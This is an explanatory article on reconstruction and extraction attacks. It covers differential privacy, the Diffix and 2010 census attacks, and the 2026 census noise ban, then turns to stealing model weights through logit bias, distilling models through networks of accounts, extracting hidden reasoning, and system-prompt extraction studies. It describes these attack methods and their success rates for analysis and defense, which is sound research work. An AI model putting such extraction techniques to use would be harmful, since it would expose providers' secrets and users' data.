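In exchange, the guarantee is slightly weaker because it adds a small allowance, δ, to the limit on each probability. The table shows the scale of the noise in each count for a total budget of 1 and a δ of one in a million.

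| Number of counts | Simple addition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 100 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 172 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 544 |

Simple addition is better for ten counts, but advanced composition needs far less noise for large numbers of counts because the noise grows only with the square root of the number of questions. If the hospital answers as many questions as it has patients, the noise scale is 544, a few times the square root of 10,000. That is close to the level above which the fast reconstruction attack stops working. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* notes that differentially private methods can sometimes match the limits on accuracy that such attacks imply.

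Once the privacy budget is used up, the keeper must stop answering new questions about those records. If the keeper decides in advance how much of the budget each question uses, this refusal reveals nothing about the data, because anyone could have predicted it.

Collusion still matters if each user has a separate budget. Twenty users with a budget of 1 each can pool their answers, which weakens the guarantee against the group to that of a single user with a budget of 20. A single budget shared by everyone solves this but, as with a shared audit history, lets one user use it all up.

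### What the guarantee covers

Nothing people do with the answers can weaken the protection, as long as they don't go back to the records. They can average the answers, run a linear program on them or combine them with a voter list. Any conclusion they reach corresponds to some set of answers, and the definition already limits how much one record can change the probability of that set. The keeper can also clean up the results, for instance by changing a count of −3 to 0, or repeat a released noisy count any number of times, without using more of the privacy budget.

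The protection weakens for groups. If the limit for one person is ε, the limit for k people together is kε. If ε is 1, changing the records of a family of five could make an answer up to e⁵ (about 148) times as likely, so a snooper might well learn that a hereditary disease runs in the family. The protection also weakens when one patient has many records. If the keeper protects each hospital visit separately, a patient with 20 visits gets a guarantee 20 times weaker.

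Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about the population as a whole. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of the 20,463 residents identified as White alone in 2020. Anyone who guesses that a particular resident, Jane Doe, is White will be right with that probability. The guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the census form, so it doesn't disclose her answers. The same limit matters for system prompts because they shape every reply, although researchers have adapted differential privacy to a model's context.

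### Diffix and its consistent noise

A business that buys access to customer data may not want a privacy budget that runs out. Aircloak promised that its commercial product, Diffix, would answer unlimited questions with very little noise. Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, report that Diffix's designers presented it as a practical alternative to differential privacy, and that Aircloak listed Telefonica, DZ Bank and Cisco among its partners. According to Aircloak, the French data protection authority had found that Diffix met the European standard for anonymous data.

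Diffix sits between the analyst and the database. For each condition in a question, it adds two random numbers to the true count, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One number depends only on the wording of the condition, so "age = 37" always adds the same amount. The other also depends on which people match all the conditions in the question. A question with three conditions therefore gets six random numbers, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 2.4.

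Consistent noise stops a snooper from averaging out the noise by repeating one question, but Denning found in 1980 that a snooper can still do it by combining answers to different questions. Diffix's designers tried to prevent this by banning OR and restricting mathematical operations. Diffix also suppresses answers about very small groups. The cutoff averages four people but varies from group to group, so a snooper can't rely on an exact threshold.

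From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 to anyone who could break its system. Cohen and Nissim used the 2007 version of the reconstruction attack, which needs questions about random groups. Describing a random group normally takes many conditions, and each one adds noise. They got around this with a single condition that selected clients by a digit in the result of a calculation on each client's number.

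They attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank to learn which had a particular status. They asked 3,500 questions about each of four ranges of client numbers, which contained 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, well below the square root of the number of loans in even the smallest range. The attack recovered the status of every loan in all four.

The attack required a list of the client numbers, but Cohen and Nissim found in a simulation that the same method could recover most of those too. It found 11 of the 12 numbers in use among 100 possible numbers and wrongly included none.

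A differentially private system could not have given such accurate answers. Under advanced composition, answering 3,500 counts with a total privacy budget of 1 requires noise with a scale of about 320, more than twice the number of loans in the largest range, which makes the answers useless. A keeper of data on 142 people can answer only a few queries accurately.

Aircloak confirmed that the attack had achieved the best possible score under the contest's rules. It later reported that only two teams had succeeded and that it had fixed both weaknesses. Cohen and Nissim had not examined the fixes, which added new restrictions to the query language. Such restrictions can stop a known attack but don't guarantee protection against new ones.

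### Using the noise itself

Gadotti and colleagues found a way to learn a secret from the noise. Suppose Mr. X is the only person who fits a description made up of five facts, and a snooper wants to know whether he has HIV. The snooper asks two questions:

- How many people fit four of the facts and do not have HIV?
- How many of those people do not fit the fifth fact?

Only Mr. X could be in the first group and not the second. If he has HIV, he is in neither, so the two groups are identical and most of the noise cancels when the snooper subtracts one answer from the other, leaving a difference with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If he doesn't have HIV, the groups differ by one person, and all the noise that depends on who is in the group changes, which raises the standard deviation to about 3.5. The snooper repeats this with a different fact left out each time and measures how widely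 the differences vary.

The attack on Diffix is a tracker attack that also uses the noise as a source of information. Diffix added enough noise to hide a difference of one person between two counts, but an attacker who subtracted one count from the other could tell from the amount of noise left whether that person had been counted. Gadotti and colleagues inferred the secret attribute with 89.4% accuracy from five known attributes, on an artificial dataset chosen to suit the attack.

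A stronger version of the attack adds redundant conditions that have a large effect on the answer only if the secret has a certain value. It also includes a check of whether it is likely to work on a given person. On four real datasets, it could target at least 93% of the people and inferred the secret correctly for 93.3% to 97.1% of those targeted, using a median of 304 questions per person. An optimized version targeted 55.4% of people with 91.7% accuracy, using at most 32 questions per person.

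Gadotti and colleagues concluded that limiting the number of questions would not stop their attacks. A strict limit would reduce the number of victims, since attacking each person takes 32 questions and a limit of 1,000 would therefore allow attacks on only 31 people. But it would not protect any particular person the snooper chose to attack.

They did not conclude that every keeper should switch to differential privacy. They noted that its methods usually suit one particular use, that keepers often have to add a great deal of noise and sharply limit the number of questions, and that software mistakes can break the guarantee. They suggested that a system without a proof might still be adequate if its keeper also used other security measures, such as monitoring what analysts ask.

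### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau publishes its tables for everyone at once, so an attacker can't choose the questions. But from the 2010 census, which counted 308,745,538 people, it released more than 150 billion statistics. Many of them describe individual census blocks, some of which have only one resident.

The Bureau protected these tables by swapping the locations of some households before adding up the totals. It considered the swapped records themselves too sensitive to publish. When it released individual records, it included only a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. The Bureau did not apply these rules to tables because it assumed that adding records together made them safe.

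Abowd and colleagues, a team of Bureau staff, former staff and contractors, tested that assumption by trying to rebuild the swapped records from 34 sets of published tables. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the final version of their study in 2025. The method can be done by hand for one block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that the block's only resident is White, another that this resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Combining the tables gives his full record, which appears in none of them.

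For larger blocks, every published count gives an equation, and standard software can search for a set of whole records that satisfies all of them. Only one set of records fits the tables for a 16-resident block in Jefferson County, Alabama, so anyone who knows a man in his late sixties there can learn his recorded race and ethnicity. The tables were exact totals of the swapped records, so the team didn't have to allow for noise.

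They also calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. Only one solution existed for 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker can work this out from public data, and so knows that the records for these blocks are identical to those in the Bureau's swapped file when ages are put in 38 groups. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the records could differ from the swapped file.

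To attach names, the team then matched the rebuilt records by block, sex and age to two lists of people, and checked whether the race and ethnicity in each record agreed with that person's census response. With commercial data from around 2010, the attack produced 166.1 million matches, of which 68.5 million (41.2%) were correct. Many of the commercial records had the wrong address or age. With accurate names, addresses and ages from the census itself, the attack produced 267.8 million matches, of which 208.5 million (77.9%) were correct.

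### Is it better than guessing?

Critics had attacked the Bureau's earlier results, which reported 179 million correct identifications. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would assign different identities to the records. The calculation of how far reconstructions can differ largely answers this objection. Many reconstructions do fit the tables for the country as a whole, especially if they must include exact ages, but for 97 million people they all agree on everything except exact age within an age group.

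A more serious objection is that an attacker could do as well without any reconstruction. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, inferred race and ethnicity directly from the published statistics and called this a "non-attack" because census data are supposed to support such inferences. Francis, who also helped design Diffix, built on work by Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper. By Francis's account, they simulated a random reconstruction from national statistics and found it roughly as effective as the Bureau's.

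Abowd and colleagues tested two simple ways to guess a person's race and ethnicity. One always chooses the most common combination in the block, and the other chooses at random, weighted by each combination's share of the block's population. The table shows how often each method was right when it matched a record to a person.

| Method | Everyone, commercial data | Everyone, accurate data | Most exposed people, accurate data |
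|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random, in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.2% |

For the population as a whole, the critics were right. Guessing the most common answer did better than the reconstruction with commercial data and almost as well with accurate data. The figure of 208.5 million correct matches is therefore a poor measure of how much the census tables leaked.

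The last column, which is the Bureau's reply, covers people who differ from the most common race and ethnicity in their block, are the only person there of their sex and age group, and live in a block with only one solution. Of these roughly 3.4 million people, the attack matched 2.4 million to a record, 2.3 million of them correctly. If nine people in a block are White and one is Asian, always guessing "White" is right 90% of the time but always wrong about the Asian resident. Reconstruction finds that resident's answer, which it could not do if the resident had not taken part in the census.

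Jarmin and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, also defended the Bureau's work against Francis and Muralidhar and argued that Muralidhar's analysis gives results similar to the Bureau's once the mathematics is corrected.

The attacker still faces some uncertainty, since even a perfect copy of the swapped file contains swapped households. Many people don't regard their race as a secret, but the same method works on other facts in the tables. In *Research highlights*, the privacy consultant Ted describes a study showing that an attacker could identify transgender young people by linking reconstructed records from successive releases and looking for a change in recorded gender. Another study showed that public statistics could reveal which families in subsidized housing live with more people than the rules allow, which could lead to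 their eviction.

Publishing fewer tables doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a third study that Ted describes, the attacker proves individual claims, such as that a block has exactly one resident aged 70, by checking that they are true in every reconstruction that fits the data. This can work even when there are many such reconstructions.

### Noise in the 2020 census

The Bureau replaced its 2010 method with a system based on differential privacy. The new system left the state populations that determine seats in Congress exact, but added noise to the detailed data that states use to draw voting districts. It added noise to counts for areas of every size, from the whole country down to the block, and then adjusted them so that they were whole numbers and added up correctly.

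The Bureau chose a large budget for the redistricting data, with an ε of 17.14 for information about people and 2.47 for housing units. At 17.14, the formula allows one person's record to make an answer up to about 28 million times as likely, which is a very weak guarantee by itself. But this limit describes the worst case, and Abowd and colleagues ran their attack on 2010 data protected in different ways to see how much the system helped in practice.

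| Protection | Rebuilt records that match real responses | Correct guesses about the most exposed people |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 method | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 62.6% | 77.9% |
| 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.8% |

Against the 2020 system, the attack did barely better on the most exposed people than random guessing, which was right 20.2% of the time. Swapping half of all homes gave much weaker protection and made most statistics far less accurate. This is good evidence that the 2020 system protects against the attack the team tried, but it does not replace the stronger guarantee of a small privacy budget.

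The noise has the greatest effect in small places. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 8% of the rebuilt records matched real responses, compared with 76% in blocks with at least 1,000. This protects people in small blocks but makes the statistics for those blocks much less reliable. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), early tests alarmed many users, who feared the redistricting data would be unusable. Alabama officials sued to stop the new system but eventually dropped the case, and states across the country used the noisy data to draw their districts.

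### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the government ordered the Census Bureau to stop adding noise to its statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) makes coarsening the preferred method, which means publishing less detail, such as rounded numbers or age groups. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data but does not affect data already published. It describes the order as a response to concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and trustworthy.

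The order rules out differential privacy, because a method without randomness can satisfy the definition only if it gives the same answer for every database. The reconstruction theorems still apply to rounded figures, because the theorems cover small errors from any source.

Withholding figures has its own drawbacks. Anyone can find a single missing figure by subtraction, so the keeper has to hide others as well. Abowd and colleagues tested rules adapted from the 1980 census. Even without hiding these additional figures, the rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables. States need those tables to draw districts with equal populations, and the Bureau can't know in advance where the new boundaries will be.

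John Abowd, who led the change to differential privacy as the Bureau's chief scientist, told Michigan Public that the plans for the 2030 redistricting data would "have to be completely redesigned". He expected most mapmakers to find heavily coarsened data unusable. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users predicts that the order's wider effects will be less privacy, less usable data, or both.

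Some effects were visible within months. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) reports that the Bureau indefinitely delayed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual survey of households. In August, Bureau leaders said they were not discontinuing any data products, according to the Data Foundation's *Understanding DAO 216-26*. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that officials also conceded the ban would make some data impossible to publish.

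The Census Bureau plans to release a trial version of its 2030 data for public comment in mid-2027 and to move the American Community Survey fully to the new methods by 2029. A new president will take office in January 2029 and could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but by then the Bureau will have spent more than two years preparing to publish data without added noise.

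## How much each answer from an AI model gives away, 2016–2026

Unlike the Census Bureau, which chooses which tables to publish, companies that sell access to machine-learning models let customers choose their own questions, as the hospital's computer does for researchers. By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the smaller firm BigML all offered such a service. A customer uploads data, the service trains a model on it, and on some services other people can then pay for predictions. The model's owner wants to keep the model itself secret. The owner may have paid a lot for it, or may use it to catch spam, and anyone who learns how a spam filter works can write messages that get past it.

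### Copying a simple model

These services usually returned a probability with each prediction, and customers could use the probabilities to copy the model, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Their simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a case by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. With two facts, x₁ and x₂, the formula is

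p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)))

An attacker can undo the conversion:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker chose x₁ and x₂ and has seen p, so each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights, just as each total gave an equation in the students' scores.

Suppose a lender's model predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, using only whether the applicant has a job (x₁) and whether they have unpaid debts (x₂). Someone can work out the whole model from its answers to three questions.

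| Invented applicant | Model's answer | ln(p/(1 − p)) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job, no debts | 26.9% | −1 | b = −1 |
| Job, no debts | 73.1% | 1 | w₁ = 2 |
| No job, debts | 4.74% | −3 | w₂ = −2 |

The attacker can now make predictions without paying. An applicant with both a job and debts scores −1 + 2 − 2 = −1, so the model would return 26.9%.

A logistic regression with d input features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 well-chosen questions are enough to copy it, however much data its owner trained it on. An auditor could refuse the last question, but a service that stopped after d answers would be of little use to paying customers. Tramèr and colleagues trained stand-ins for real targets on public data and copied the logistic regressions with 41 questions on average. At Google's prices, this would have cost less than 10 cents.

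"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" (2016) also reports that the researchers copied models on two live services, using their own accounts. Copying a model on Amazon that recognized handwritten digits took 650 questions, 70 seconds and 7 cents, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are not linear. Copying a small one with 2,225 unknowns took 11,125 questions, and the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time.

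### Rounding and hiding the probabilities

The obvious defense is to make the answers less precise. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack on models with several categories. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that didn't use probabilities.

If the service returns only a label, such as "will repay", the attacker has to search for inputs at which the label changes, much as a snooper can find an exact count from rounded answers. For the simple models, the attack took about 2,050 questions on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities. Google's minimum price was then 50 cents per 1,000 questions, so the attack would still have cost only about a dollar.

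Differential privacy does not prevent this copying if the owner uses it only to protect the training data. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a useless training method that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. It protects the data perfectly, yet an attacker can still recover the weights. To protect the model, the owner would have to limit how much the answers reveal about the weights. Tramèr and colleagues left open how to do that.

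### Recovering a layer of a language model

Large language models have billions of weights and are far from linear, but their last step is linear. Before that step, the model reduces the preceding text to a list of a few thousand numbers. The last layer multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights to produce a score, called a logit, for each token in a vocabulary that may contain 100,000 tokens.

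The scores therefore contain much less variety than their number suggests. If the model's internal list had two numbers, an attacker who had seen the scores for two unrelated prompts could write the scores for any other prompt as a combination of those two sets. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected scores for more and more prompts until every new set of scores was a combination of earlier sets. The number of prompts this took gave them the length of the internal list. Audit Expert uses the same kind of check to decide whether a new question adds anything to earlier answers.

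An attacker can also use the scores to recover the last layer's weights, but can't tell the table's original columns from mixtures of them. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer from two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total. They also found the length of the internal list in gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering that model's entire last layer would cost less than $2,000.

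Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their figure of 4,096 for the length in gpt-3.5-turbo was partly a guess. They measured about 4,600, but assumed that errors had inflated the result and that the designers had chosen a power of two.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. But the attack was the first to extract precise information about the weights of a commercial language model by asking it questions.

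### What the providers could change

OpenAI's interface showed log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting let developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for instance to block a word. An attacker could combine these two seemingly harmless features to work out the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues warned the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

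| Change | Effect on the attack | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | They lose a way to control the output |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Prevents it | They can block tokens but not adjust them |
| Forbid logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request | Makes it about ten times as expensive | They can't use both at once |
| Add noise to the scores | Prevents it if there is enough noise | The model may become less useful |
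| Limit the number of logit-bias questions about each prompt | Hides internal lists above a chosen length | The provider must track everyone's questions |

The limit on questions has two problems familiar from query auditing. If the provider based the limit on the length of the secret internal list, anyone who found the limit would learn the length, so the two have to be independent. The provider also has to count all users' questions together, since one person may have several accounts, but Carlini and colleagues warn that a shared history can create its own privacy risks.

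If a service hides log-probabilities but still allows logit bias, an attacker can recover them by raising a token's score little by little until the model chooses it. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that hiding log-probabilities would raise the cost of their method from about $500 to about $16,000. They knew of no way to recover the scores without logit bias, but said that removing it could make the service much less useful.

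An interface that shows only the chosen token can also leak information through rounding. In theory it reveals only the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which token is chosen. But computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, and *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) found that this rounding can change which token is chosen. Under certain assumptions about the software, an attacker can use this to work out the exact scores of two tokens in at most 52 queries. In tests, the leak disappeared when the software subtracted the highest score from all the scores before applying the bias.

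Finlayson and colleagues concluded that the benefits of leaving the information visible outweighed the harm, and argued that providers should consider doing so. Customers can use it to check whether a provider has changed a model without telling them, and a competitor cannot rebuild the model from the length of the internal list.

### Withholding the reasoning

An attacker can acquire a model's abilities without its weights by writing questions, collecting the model's answers and training another model to give similar ones (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*). The last step is called distillation, and companies often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

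A model trained to copy another learns more if the answers include the original's reasoning. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that in OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, models trained on exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries.

OpenAI and Anthropic already show customers at most a summary of a model's reasoning, but a model can sometimes be made to repeat the hidden reasoning in an ordinary reply. In an internal OpenAI test, attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei reports that OpenAI now also scans what a model sends to outside tools, and discards the model's earlier reasoning if someone edits the conversation that led to it.

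Anthropic reports a similar improvement in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which estimates that new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning.

These defenses also affect honest customers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but customers may have to pay for a blocked request. O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and a customer who can't see it may step in too late to prevent harm.

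### Networks of accounts

Limiting how many questions each account can ask fails if one attacker controls many accounts, just as auditing each database user's queries separately fails when users pool their answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 each, so a limit of 1,000 questions per account would not have stopped the average account.

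Many of the accounts belonged to services that resell access to AI models. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy the model with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. A single prompt, such as a request for careful data analysis with the reasoning shown, could look harmless. Anthropic could recognize the campaign only by looking across accounts, where variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times.

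Other reports describe the same tactic. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation to extract hidden reasoning that began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations. A 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns by three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, adds that copiers spread their requests over several cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions so that no single company sees the whole pattern. Even a provider that keeps one history for all its users may therefore see only part of an attack.

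Copiers can also use answers that other people requested. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that it is harder to prevent copiers from buying conversations from third parties. The people whose conversations are sold may not know that they are helping a copier.

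The evidence that attackers pool accounts is fairly strong, because two companies and three government agencies describe it. The case against particular companies depends largely on technical records that outsiders can't check. None of the three accused companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. These campaigns aimed to copy a model's abilities, which takes enormous numbers of answers and leaves a pattern that a provider can detect. Someone who wants only a system prompt may need far fewer answers.

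### Counting the questions an attacker needs

Kaneko and Baldwin tried to measure how many questions an attacker needs to ask. They used the same methods to extract system prompts, recover unlearned text and jailbreak models, and compared the number of questions needed with the leakage from each answer, measured in bits. They tested seven models: three sizes of OLMo 2, two versions of Llama 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They used DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-4o-mini only for jailbreaks, so the results for system prompts and unlearned text come entirely from models with public weights.

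The attacker saw one of four things:

- the text of the answer
- the text and log-probabilities
- the text and the model's reasoning
- all three

Some attacks adapted each question to the earlier answers, while others only paraphrased a fixed set of requests. No attack used more than 2,000 questions.

Successful attacks took about a thousand questions when the models returned only text, about a hundred when they also returned log-probabilities, and a few dozen when they showed their reasoning. Making the models' word choices less random reduced the leakage and increased the number of questions needed. Paraphrasing attacks needed far more questions than adaptive attacks and didn't benefit from log-probabilities because they didn't use them.

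This comparison is the study's most useful result for a provider, and it does not depend on any theory. However, it includes only one model built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1. The OLMo models and gpt-4o-mini showed their working because the researchers asked them to think step by step. Even the higher number would not be much of an obstacle for a determined attacker. In the campaigns Anthropic described, two accounts together asked more than a thousand questions on average.

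### The minimum for a yes-or-no secret

Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a theorem about the fewest questions that any attacker could need. If each answer leaks at most I bits and the attacker accepts a probability ε of being wrong, their minimum is

log₂(1/ε)/I

The formula fails for the simplest secret, a yes-or-no fact. Suppose a user wants to know whether a system prompt mentions refunds, both possibilities are equally likely, and the model always answers truthfully. The user needs to ask only one question, because the answer leaks the one bit that is secret. But for a 1% chance of error, the formula gives a minimum of log₂(100), or about 6.6 questions, which rounds up to seven.

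The mistake is in the last step of the proof. The proof correctly says that the attacker must gain enough information to remove most of the initial uncertainty. It then replaces that amount with log₂(1/ε), which can be larger than the whole secret. A yes-or-no secret contains at most one bit, so nobody needs to collect 6.6 bits to learn it. For two equally likely possibilities, the correct minimum is

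(1 − h(ε))/I

where h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability ε. For an error of 1%, this gives 0.92/I, so a perfectly reliable answer meets the minimum with one question.

The published formula also fails when answers are unreliable. If each answer is right three times out of four, each one leaks about 0.19 bits, and the formula gives a minimum of 36 questions. But if the errors are independent, an attacker who asks the same question 19 times and takes the majority answer is wrong less than 1% of the time. A provider who trusted the formula and cut users off after 30 questions would not protect the secret.

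Their second theorem, which is correct, gives the same formula as an upper limit, apart from a constant, on the average number of questions a good attacker needs. The attacker keeps a running count of the evidence and stops when one side is far enough ahead. In the example, each answer changes the odds by a factor of three, so a lead of five answers gives odds of 243 to 1. Reaching that lead takes about ten questions on average, well below 36. For a yes-or-no secret, a provider can therefore use the formula to estimate how many questions may be enough for an attacker, but not how many are safe to allow.

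### The minimum for a long secret

The paper has a separate formula for secrets with many possible values, such as the full text of a system prompt. The argument has three steps:

1. If there are K equally likely values, the attacker starts with log₂ K bits of uncertainty.
2. N answers can remove at most N × I bits.
3. An attacker who names the right value with an error of at most ε can have no more than 1 + ε log₂ K bits of uncertainty left. This is a standard result called Fano's inequality.

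The number of questions is therefore at least

((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I

This bound is valid. For example, if a secret contains 2,000 bits and each answer leaks 2 bits, an attacker who accepts a 10% chance of error needs at least (1,800 − 1)/2 questions, or about 900.

Kaneko and Baldwin then simplify this to the formula they used for yes-or-no secrets. The simplified version leaves out the length of the secret, so for a long secret it is true but almost useless.

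| Accepted chance of error | Minimum from the full formula | Minimum from the simplified formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 |
| 10% | 900 | 2 |
| 1% | 990 | 4 |

In the full formula, the number of answers an attacker needs depends mainly on the length of the secret, and requiring more certainty increases it only a little. The formula applies to a group of colluding users as well as to one person, because it counts all the answers given, whoever receives them.

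To rely on the bound, though, a provider has to guarantee that no answer leaks more than 2 bits. A model that repeats its whole system prompt gives away all 2,000 bits in one reply. An average of 2 bits per answer over ordinary conversations does not protect the prompt, because an attacker will look for the questions that leak most.

The limit must also hold whatever the attacker has already learned. For a random four-digit code, the answer to "Is it 4831?" leaks only about 0.0015 bits at first, but a full bit once the attacker has narrowed the code down to 4831 and one other possibility. The bound also assumes that the attacker wants the exact secret. An attacker who is satisfied with most of the text, or who can guess parts of it because many system prompts are alike, needs less information.

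### What the fitted slopes show

To test their theory, Kaneko and Baldwin plotted the number of questions against the estimated leakage, with both on logarithmic scales. If doubling the leakage halves the number of questions, the points fall on a line with a slope of −1. For adaptive attacks, the seven models' average slopes were between −1.03 and −0.97. For the paraphrasing attacks, they were between −0.32 and 0.26, so leakage was a poor predictor of how many questions those attacks took.

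The paper states that none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1. Its table has an exception, DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.039), but that model's slope is −1.03, so the difference hardly matters.

The slopes are good evidence that, in these experiments, estimated leakage predicted how quickly adaptive attacks succeeded. They don't show that the formula is a true minimum. Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive attack beat it, but that result covers only the attacks they tried.

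The slopes are also a poor measure of how much of a hidden text each answer revealed, because the measured leakage is information about whether the attack succeeded, such as whether the recovered text reached the similarity threshold of 0.80. Success is a yes-or-no outcome, even when the secret is a long document.

Attacks that get more information from each reply would probably need fewer questions even if the theory were wrong, because success is judged from the reply itself. If an attack works at random once in 1,000 tries, it takes 1,000 questions on average, and a reply that shows whether it worked carries about 0.011 bits. If it works once in 100 tries, it takes 100 questions on average, and each reply carries about 0.081 bits. The number of questions falls by a factor of ten while the leakage per reply rises by a factor of seven, which is a slope of about −1.2 on a log-log plot.

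The experiments therefore do not test the bound for long secrets. To test it, researchers would have to estimate how many bits of the hidden text itself each reply reveals.

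## Protecting system prompts, 2023–2026

A researcher can write a secret system prompt for a model and compare whatever an attacker recovers with the original. Extraction is therefore easier to measure for system prompts than for a safety rule that nobody has written down, but studies differ widely in what they count as recovery.

### How much attackers recover

In early 2023, users found that simple questions could make Microsoft's Bing Chat reveal its instructions. Later that year, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito published one of the first systematic studies of prompt extraction. According to *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025), the study showed that simple text attacks could extract secret prompts from a wide range of models with high precision.

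Undefended models can still leak their system prompts. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models using prompts from a public collection. Two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, recovered the exact text 73% to 95% of the time. However, all four models date from 2024 or earlier.

Results for commercial models are harder to check because outsiders don't know what the hidden prompts contain. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 of these models in January 2026 with a program that chose among 28 techniques and made up to 20 attempts per model. The paper reported success with all 41, but it defined success as a model describing its instructions consistently, with an average similarity of at least 0.7 between attempts. Only 2% of the recovered prompts were verbatim, and 68% contained little more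 than the model's identity and generic principles such as being helpful.

A model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never gave the right one. Comparisons with known text are more informative. Zheng and colleagues got a description from Grok 4.1 Fast that had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt its developer had published. In a test with four leading models and known prompts, the average similarity was 0.72.

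Long, structured prompts are harder to recover. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on GPT-4o with 150 system prompts, ranging from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. An older attack did steadily worse as the prompts became more complex. The paper's own attack recovered 31% of the important keywords on average, with a similarity in meaning of 0.75. The simplest attack scored 0.50 for similarity but recovered only 17% of the keywords, so a middling similarity score may be very weak evidence that a prompt was recovered.

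They also tested six agents that are built on GPT-4o and show users only their final actions. Their attack recovered 4% to 77% of the keywords, while older attacks usually recovered none.

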